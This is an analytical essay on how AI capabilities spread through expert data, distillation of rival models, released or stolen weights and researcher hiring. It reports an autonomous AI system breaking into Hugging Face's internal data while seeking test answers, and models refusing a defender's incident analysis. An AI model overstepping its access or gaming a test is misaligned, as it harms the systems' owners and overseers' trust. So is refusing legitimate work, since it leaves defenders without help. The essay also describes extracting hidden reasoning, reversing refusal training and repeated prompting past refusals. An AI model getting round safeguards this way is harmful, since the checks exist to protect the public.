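OpenAI published HealthBench, a medical test for AI models, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI models. The physicians wrote separate grading criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total by OpenAI's count, or about 10 per conversation and 185 per physician.

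Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model's score on a conversation is

score = points for the criteria its answer meets ÷ the highest total it could have earned

Suppose a user describes chest pain. An answer earns 10 points if it tells the user to call an ambulance and 5 if it asks when the pain began, and loses 8 if it recommends a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria gets 2 points out of 15, or 13 percent. Another OpenAI model decides which criteria an answer meets, so no physician has to read it. OpenAI found that this grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

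OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but developers can also use the same kind of criteria to train them, with the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the data company Scale AI, describes training a model this way with checklists for medicine and science. The resulting model did better on part of HealthBench, although another model had written the checklists.

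According to the survey, the average HealthBench score of leading models doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. The doubling does not show that the physicians improved any model, because HealthBench only measures performance. OpenAI also asked physicians to write ideal replies. Those who could see answers from its September 2024 models improved on them, but those who saw answers from its April 2025 models did not. On ordinary health questions, a physician may already be less useful to a developer for writing answers than for judging other answers or thinking of harder questions.

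### A market for recorded expertise

In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Mercor, an American company that recruits specialists for AI developers, said it had more than 30,000 experts. It said they earned over $85 an hour on average and that it paid out more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, Mercor would pay out in about a month what the Moscow center paid weapons scientists in all of 2005, $43.9 million, without adjusting for inflation.

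Mercor published these figures in a fundraising announcement, so it had a reason to make them sound large. They also imply that most of the 30,000 people were not working on a typical day. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day buys about 17,600 hours, or an average of 35 minutes per person. This is mostly occasional work for people with other jobs, unlike the full-time employment of a Soviet weapons laboratory.

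Other American firms sell finished products instead of experts' hours. CNAS names Scale AI and Mechanize as suppliers of expert data and of practice environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models by reinforcement learning. It calls the equivalent Chinese industry underdeveloped and suggests that Chinese developers may therefore depend more on the answers of American models. Developers that cannot easily hire experts can instead question a model that has already learned from them.

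### What the specialist sells

An AI developer that pays a physician to write criteria keeps them and can use them on every later model. The physician can still use her skill to work for a competitor if her contract allows it.

Paying an expert to do something else would stop her from writing the next set of criteria, but the earlier ones would remain in use, as an engineer's drawings would.

The record loses value with time. Treatment guidelines change, and training on a set of criteria improves a model little once it meets nearly all of them. Developers therefore keep needing harder material, so the specialist's future work has some value, and paying her to stop could slow development of the next model a little. The record is also incomplete, because a criterion such as "asks when the pain began" captures a physician's judgment but not the experience behind it.

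### Training on another model's answers

Distillation began as a way to save money by moving what a group of models had learned into a single smaller one. Researchers used to run many models together to get better answers, which was slow and expensive. Quanta Magazine quotes Oriol Vinyals, who wrote the original paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean, on the idea. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

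Ordinary training treats all wrong answers alike. As Vinyals put it, a model that mistook a dog for a fox got the same penalty as one that mistook a dog for a pizza. The teacher's probabilities show that a fox is the more reasonable mistake. In distillation, the student learns to match them by minimizing

loss = −(t₁ log s₁ + t₂ log s₂ + … + tₙ log sₙ)

where t₁ is the teacher's probability for the first possible answer, s₁ is the student's, and so on. The loss is lowest when the two agree on every answer. Developers often also flatten both sets of probabilities, so that the small ones count for more, and mix in the loss on the correct label. The table shows two students looking at a picture of a dog, with invented numbers.

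| | Dog | Fox | Pizza | Loss using only the label "dog" | Loss using the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.358 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.533 |

Training on the teacher's probabilities corrects student B, which gives pizza a higher probability than fox when shown a dog, whereas the label alone does not distinguish between the students.

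A language model works the same way, except that the possible answers are the next words or pieces of words, and the loss adds up over the whole text. A company that sells access to its model usually sends customers only the text, so the student can only learn to make the teacher's actual words more likely. In *Wax On, Weights Off*, the blogger jdsemrau calls this the weak form of distillation. A buyer who asks often enough can recover some of the lost information by estimating the probabilities from the answers. If a teacher gives "fox" a 9 percent chance and its answers are drawn at random, it will answer "fox" about 9 times in 100.

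Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning gives a student model much more to imitate than the final answer does. Many American developers hide it or show only a summary, so rivals have tried to extract it.

According to CNAS, a stronger model can help train a weaker one by writing new training material, supplying its own reasoning, removing bad examples from existing data and grading the weaker model's attempts. A paid specialist could do any of these jobs.

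Companies also routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on its model-sharing site, describes distillation as widely used in the year's leading models. The disputes are about developers who train on a competitor's model without permission.

### What a student model learns

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's own answers. One, built on a model with 32 billion weights, solved 73 percent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 80 percent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, solved 47 percent. The model trained on R1's answers gained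 most of R1's ability on this kind of problem, and it learned more from those answers than the other model learned from practice.

Far fewer examples can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. This raised its score in the same competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15, a large gain, though the test is small. The model had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pre-training, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning. They could not have taught it a field that its pre-training had missed.

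A better teacher model does not always produce a better student model. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Apple researchers, better teachers generally produced better students until the gap in size between the two became too wide. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that openly documented projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works best.

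Lambert thinks outsiders overrate distillation. He thinks it is most useful when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems, and needs a first set of good answers. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning, which contributes a growing share of the final performance. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly concludes that training on a rival's output mainly helps a company catch up and does little to help it overtake the rival.

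Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a stronger claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In its own experiments, it found large gains from fewer exchanges (a request and the model's reply) than its rivals had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little on those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with most tasks, and it would matter a great deal for proliferation. But Anthropic gave no figures for these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in treating distillation as dangerous.

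Anthropic's claim that its safeguards do not transfer is better supported. Some of them are separate programs that monitor the model's conversations and block dangerous ones, and training a student on the model's answers does not copy those programs. The teacher may also refuse dangerous requests, but the student learns to do so only if the collected answers include refusals, which someone collecting useful answers has reason to discard.

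### The accusations of 2026

Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, traces the dispute to January 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output. OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to CNAS, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name those responsible.

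The numbers then rose quickly. Later that year Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese firms and gave interaction counts for five of them.

| Firm | Exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Exchanges it reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
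| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, and those customers were using Claude itself, whatever Moonshot later did with the conversations.

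On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's evidence was on a much smaller scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in July to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort, but did not say how many of the users were associated with Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded.

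The US government took the developers' side. In early September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six firms, called distillation the core of those firms' strategy, and said the Chinese government likely knew about it.

### What the accused firms answered

Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* reported after the February accusations that the three firms had not responded publicly. Moonshot has since denied part of the charge, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, meaning the model's design. This does not rule out that Moonshot also trained on answers from American models.

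China's commerce ministry replied for the whole industry, calling the American allegations groundless and threatening countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Kobie writes that Chinese officials have also claimed that American developers distilled Chinese models extensively. One possible example is the American firm Thinking Machines, which reportedly used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in early training, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

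The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its reply does not address the accusations, which are about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and banned access. The Thinking Machines case is also different, because Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download. American developers' more general complaints about others learning from their work are weaker, given how they obtained some of their own training text.

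### What outsiders could confirm

The best outside evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, carried by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The records show Chinese researchers collecting answers and code from American models, companies building software to automate the process, and the government encouraging it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The review confirms that distillation of American models is widespread in China, but it does not confirm Anthropic's counts or show which firms used fraudulent accounts.

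In early July, independent researchers recovered the hidden reasoning of models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method stopped working after the companies acknowledged the problem. These results show that the alleged extraction was possible at the time, but not who did it.

The agencies' advisory is weaker evidence than its official source suggests, because some of its details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and an earlier model, V3, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the other listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable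 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's own report mentions one distillation case involving Fable, but it was an attempt by Zhipu, not Moonshot, and Zhipu gave up.

Nobody outside the firms has measured how much the student models gained from distillation. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because those skills are easier to distill or because Chinese developers chose to work on them.

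CNAS infers from the volume of data that the gain was large. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges held 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. R1's fine-tuning data held about 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges, or roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert thinks samples this small were used for a first version or a minor experiment. The volume argument is much stronger for MiniMax, and for Alibaba after the September report.

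CNAS also argues that well-run firms would not go to so much trouble without benefiting from it. But at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost the three firms $1.5 million to $4 million, which may have been little enough to risk on a method that might not work.

### Closing the accounts

Anthropic's defenses are more like border controls than like paying Soviet scientists to stay. It looks for accounts that behave like part of a network, can ask suspicious users to prove their identity, shows summaries instead of the model's full reasoning, and bans accounts it links to a rival. The results are mixed. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Zhipu stopped trying to copy cyber skills from Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled the answers, and turned to an older Claude model and to a competitor's best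 model, whose protections its staff thought weaker. Anthropic later warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivaled one of Anthropic's strongest models at hacking, though nobody has shown how much of that ability came from distillation.

Some developers can get a model's answers without having an account. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from services that resell access. Those people may have been paying customers with ordinary purposes, so their requests would not look suspicious. Banning the reseller stops future sales, but the buyer keeps the conversations it already has.

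By November there was some evidence that the defenses mattered. Zhipu missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the account is accurate, it is better evidence that distillation was useful than any count of exchanges, because a firm that gained little from American models' answers would not have fallen behind without them. But the account rests on one source, and Zhipu did not immediately comment.

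A new American rule on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, could delay the model further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation mostly affects post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases. Limits on computing power affect the large pre-training runs that new flagship models need, so a developer that cannot rent enough chips has to wait, whatever data it has collected.

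## AI models whose weights were released or stolen

Someone with a model's weight file has the whole model and can run it without the developer's knowledge, unlike a rival that trains on the model's answers.

### What the file gives and what it lacks

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, has 235 billion weights. Compressed to one byte per weight, it is a 235-gigabyte file, which takes a little over five hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of AI chips. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so four can hold this model with room for its working data. At full load the four chips draw about 2.8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

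Smaller models need less hardware. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. People without chips can rent them or pay a hosting company to run the model. One competent engineer can start a single copy with free software, but serving thousands of customers takes a team. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026), a profile written for investors, describes running models reliably and cheaply as a growing challenge for businesses, with a recurring cost that rises with use.

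*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of the three. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines, so its actual costs may have differed.

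A weight file usually comes without the training data or the software that produced it. Its holder can train the model further on new examples, but would have to work out much of the original method to build a successor. A stolen model therefore falls behind as its developer builds better ones, although it doesn't become less capable.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own machines can monitor conversations, ban users, fix safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others download. Those copies remain after the developer deletes the original page, and their holders can pass them on or run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests builds some protection into the weights, but AISI notes that anyone who has them can often reverse that training easily. When DeepSeek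 V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers did not need to reverse the training, because asking a few more times got past the refusals.

### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. Meta reported that a version with 13 billion outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests. It gave the weights to academics and other researchers whose applications it approved case by case, and barred commercial use, but the files soon spread more widely.

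About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, where people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended the policy. It also sent takedown notices to websites. These could get a page removed but could not delete the copies on people's computers.

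Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Stanford researchers trained that version to follow instructions for less than $600, using example answers from an OpenAI model. They soon took down their public demonstration, partly because of its cost and partly because the model gave false and harmful answers. The method and the training examples stayed public, so others could repeat the work.

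In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its license, including most businesses. The leak may have made that choice easier, but Meta also had commercial reasons, since free models put pressure on rivals that charged for theirs.

Limited release failed in this case because Meta gave its approved users the file itself. If a developer sends a file to 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance that nobody does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. Careful vetting lowers the risk for each person, but a single leak is enough to end the limited release, and removing someone from the approved list afterward does not undo it.

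### Thefts in 2025 and 2026

As far as is publicly known, nobody stole the complete weights of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom customize them.

The Taiwanese journalist 林 reports in *警惕AI資安風險* (2026) that on 6 October 2026 Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials, and that it began telling customers the next day. At first it said it had detected no access to customers' models. On 24 October attackers got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran their own programs on them. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that in November Fireworks said it had found "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Inc.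 Russia lists model weights among the data the attackers reached.

Accounts differ on which break-in exposed the models. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the attackers gained access to partly built models in the first break-in. Fireworks did not say whether the attackers copied any models or what it meant by "incomplete". If parts of a file are missing, the rest is nearly useless, because every calculation passes through the whole model. If the models were still in training, the files would run, but less well than the finished versions.

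The attackers probably wanted to use the models. Fireworks described the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at other people's expense, often to resell the access. The stolen credentials let the attackers do this without needing a weight file.

An earlier break-in, at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, did not involve closed weights either. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder, an autonomous AI system, had reached internal datasets and credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models, which anyone could download anyway. The system turned out to consist of OpenAI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to a test.

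Security researchers had already shown that such companies could lose weights. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), staff at the security firm Wiz describe how they broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and a service run by SAP and reached customers' private models. They reported the flaws, and the three companies fixed them. An attacker could have used the same flaws without reporting them.

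The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none took place. The owner of copied weights, like the owner of copied drawings, may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to stay silent. But potential thieves also have less reason to steal weights than they once did, because they can wait a few months and download an open model of similar ability.

### How far open models trail

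Estimates of how long they would have to wait depend on who measures the lag and how. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day between 1 January and 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and four months is the average over all the days.

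Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on this index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points more than Kimi. The average difference over the whole period was also 8 points.

To judge whether a closed model was significantly better, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly redrawn sets of results, because test scores are uncertain. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test favors open models, since one that probably lags slightly still counts as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

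Epoch also gives two reasons why even this estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also do not always release their strongest models, so the comparison leaves some of them out.

In July 2026 AISI measured cyber skills alone, using 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were suited to a technically minded novice, and the hardest usually require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

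In AISI's second test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at cyberattacks even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the seven months in AISI's headline range, which fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

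AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the skills for the next step. The networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was about level overall with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In October, Epoch AI published a separate cyber index, in which Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 ranked first among open models.

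| Measured by | Open models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best on each day since January 2023 | Many tests combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best on each day since January 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026, in National Law Review | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall ability | about 8 months |
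| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

AISI thought the cyber gap was narrowing because its unpublished 2025 tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Epoch's October figure is at the bottom of that older range, but it comes from different tests, so comparing the two does not show whether the gap is closing. All of these estimates put the gap at less than a year.

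Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how much ability changed during those months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. When AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder.

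### Controls that keep the file in one place

The most direct control is to guard the weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments should treat the weights of the most advanced models like other sensitive information and keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. They model this on controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The difficulties they list include employees who might betray the developer and security measures that make everyone less productive.

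A hosted service doesn't give customers the weights, but a busy one needs many copies in many data centers, sometimes on machines that belong to other companies. Each copy has to be as secure as the first. Fireworks was attacked through one of its suppliers.

A developer can also limit who uses the hosted service. As of mid-2026, Anthropic offered its strongest cyber model, Mythos 5, only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review. If one of them misuses the model, Anthropic can end its access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

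### The rule that left published weights alone

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights through a regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mainly restricted exports of AI chips and sorted countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* says it would also have imposed the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

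The rule exempted any model whose weights were already published, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one. American export law generally leaves published information alone, and requiring a license for a file that anyone can download would accomplish little. But the exemptions would also have let a company avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, and each stronger open model would have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

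The training threshold would have missed important models too. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, two-thirds of the threshold, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro took about a tenth of it. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps five times the threshold, yet it scored lower than GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. If they are roughly right, they support *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), which argued before the rule appeared that the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do.

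The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on chip exports that had reached the White House budget office for review, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. The department rescinded the old rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule on overseas computing, described in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

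That November rule requires a license for chips going to data centers that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so someone with a weight file and four chips is far below it.

By then the government had found another way to control closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented and noted that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models.

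A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners. On 30 June the department lifted the requirement altogether, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned the next day with additional safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the original order. Outsiders therefore could not check its legal basis in detail.

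The episode shows how much control remains over a hosted model, and that the government may be the one to use it. The government could cut off foreign users of two hosted models with a letter, but it could not have cut off anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2.

### The case for publishing and the case against

President Macron of France drew the same contrast in June, at a summit lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. People who hold a weight file do not face that risk. AISI, which also warns about open release, says that users of open models can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on it not to change. Some of AISI's own safety research needs access to the weights.

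In July, while analyzing the attack on its systems, Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safeguards, according to Fortune. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one, and Hugging Face had no time to wait for an exception, so it switched to Zhipu's open model.

Open models also give users cheaper alternatives. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models, many of them open, handled about 61 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a large service that connects users to models from different developers. That share probably overstates worldwide use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter's customers choose among models more actively than most people do. National Law Review adds that Chinese models bring legal risks for companies subject to American export controls.

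Khlaaf and her colleagues call the claim that withholding model weights protects national security "unsubstantiated", because attackers can extract training data and some of the weights through ordinary access to a model's answers. They also think the debate neglects military surveillance and targeting, for which personal data in commercial models may matter more than who has the weights.

A closed model's capabilities do leak, but slowly, through answers that its developer can restrict, while publishing the weights gives everyone the whole model at once. Keeping weights closed therefore delays the spread of those capabilities even if it fails in the end, and the months of lag in the table are a rough measure of the delay.

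AISI describes those months as time for companies and governments to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

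Their disagreement is mostly about whether defenders use the time, and the evidence from software updates favors Papadatos. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in August Zhipu had delayed publishing the model's weights to finish safety work. By October the weights were public, and Zhipu could no longer add safeguards to the copies people had downloaded.

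## AI researchers who carry know-how from one employer to another

A developer that publishes a model's weights still keeps much of what it learned while making them. Its staff know how they trained the model and take that knowledge with them when they change employers.

### What the weights leave out

Anyone with an open model's file can read off its design, such as the number of layers of calculation and the size of each. The file does not show which documents the developer removed from the training data or which practice problems it used in reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show which changes to the method researchers tested on smaller models before a large training run and dropped because they didn't help.

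Suppose a developer tests 20 changes at $500,000 each and finds that 3 of them help. A competitor starting from scratch would spend $10 million to find the same 3. A researcher who worked on the tests can say in a minute which 3 helped and which of the other 17 looked promising for a month before they failed.

Other know-how takes longer to pass on. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, and some of them break down during the run. The people in charge learn to tell a harmless fluctuation in the results from the start of a failure, and to judge whether to carry on or restart from a saved copy. This is tacit knowledge, like the American warhead designers' sense of when to trust their computer programs.

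Developers guard their know-how separately from the weights. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A written study would not contain the weights, so Anthropic was protecting knowledge a competitor could gain by reading.

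### What companies pay for it

In 2025 Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he received the highest bonuses and Meta's shares did extremely well. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned the offer down, joined Meta a few months later for undisclosed pay, and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.

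Ruoming Pang, who had led the development of Apple's AI models, joined Meta in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. He left for OpenAI seven months later, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Such packages usually pay out over several years, so he probably gave up much of the money. High pay brought both men to Meta but did not keep them there. They are famous cases, though, and newspapers rarely write about the researchers who stay.

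Ordinary pay is also high. Observer cites a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly $1.5 million a year in salary and shares for OpenAI employees, though some of that exists only on paper until they can sell the shares.

Companies also hire groups of colleagues. Meta had recruited at least seven members of Thinking Machines' founding team by April 2026, according to Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), citing Business Insider. The start-up had about 130 employees. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skill in making biological weapons belongs to teams with shared habits. If the same is true of AI research, seven people who have worked together probably bring more than seven strangers would.

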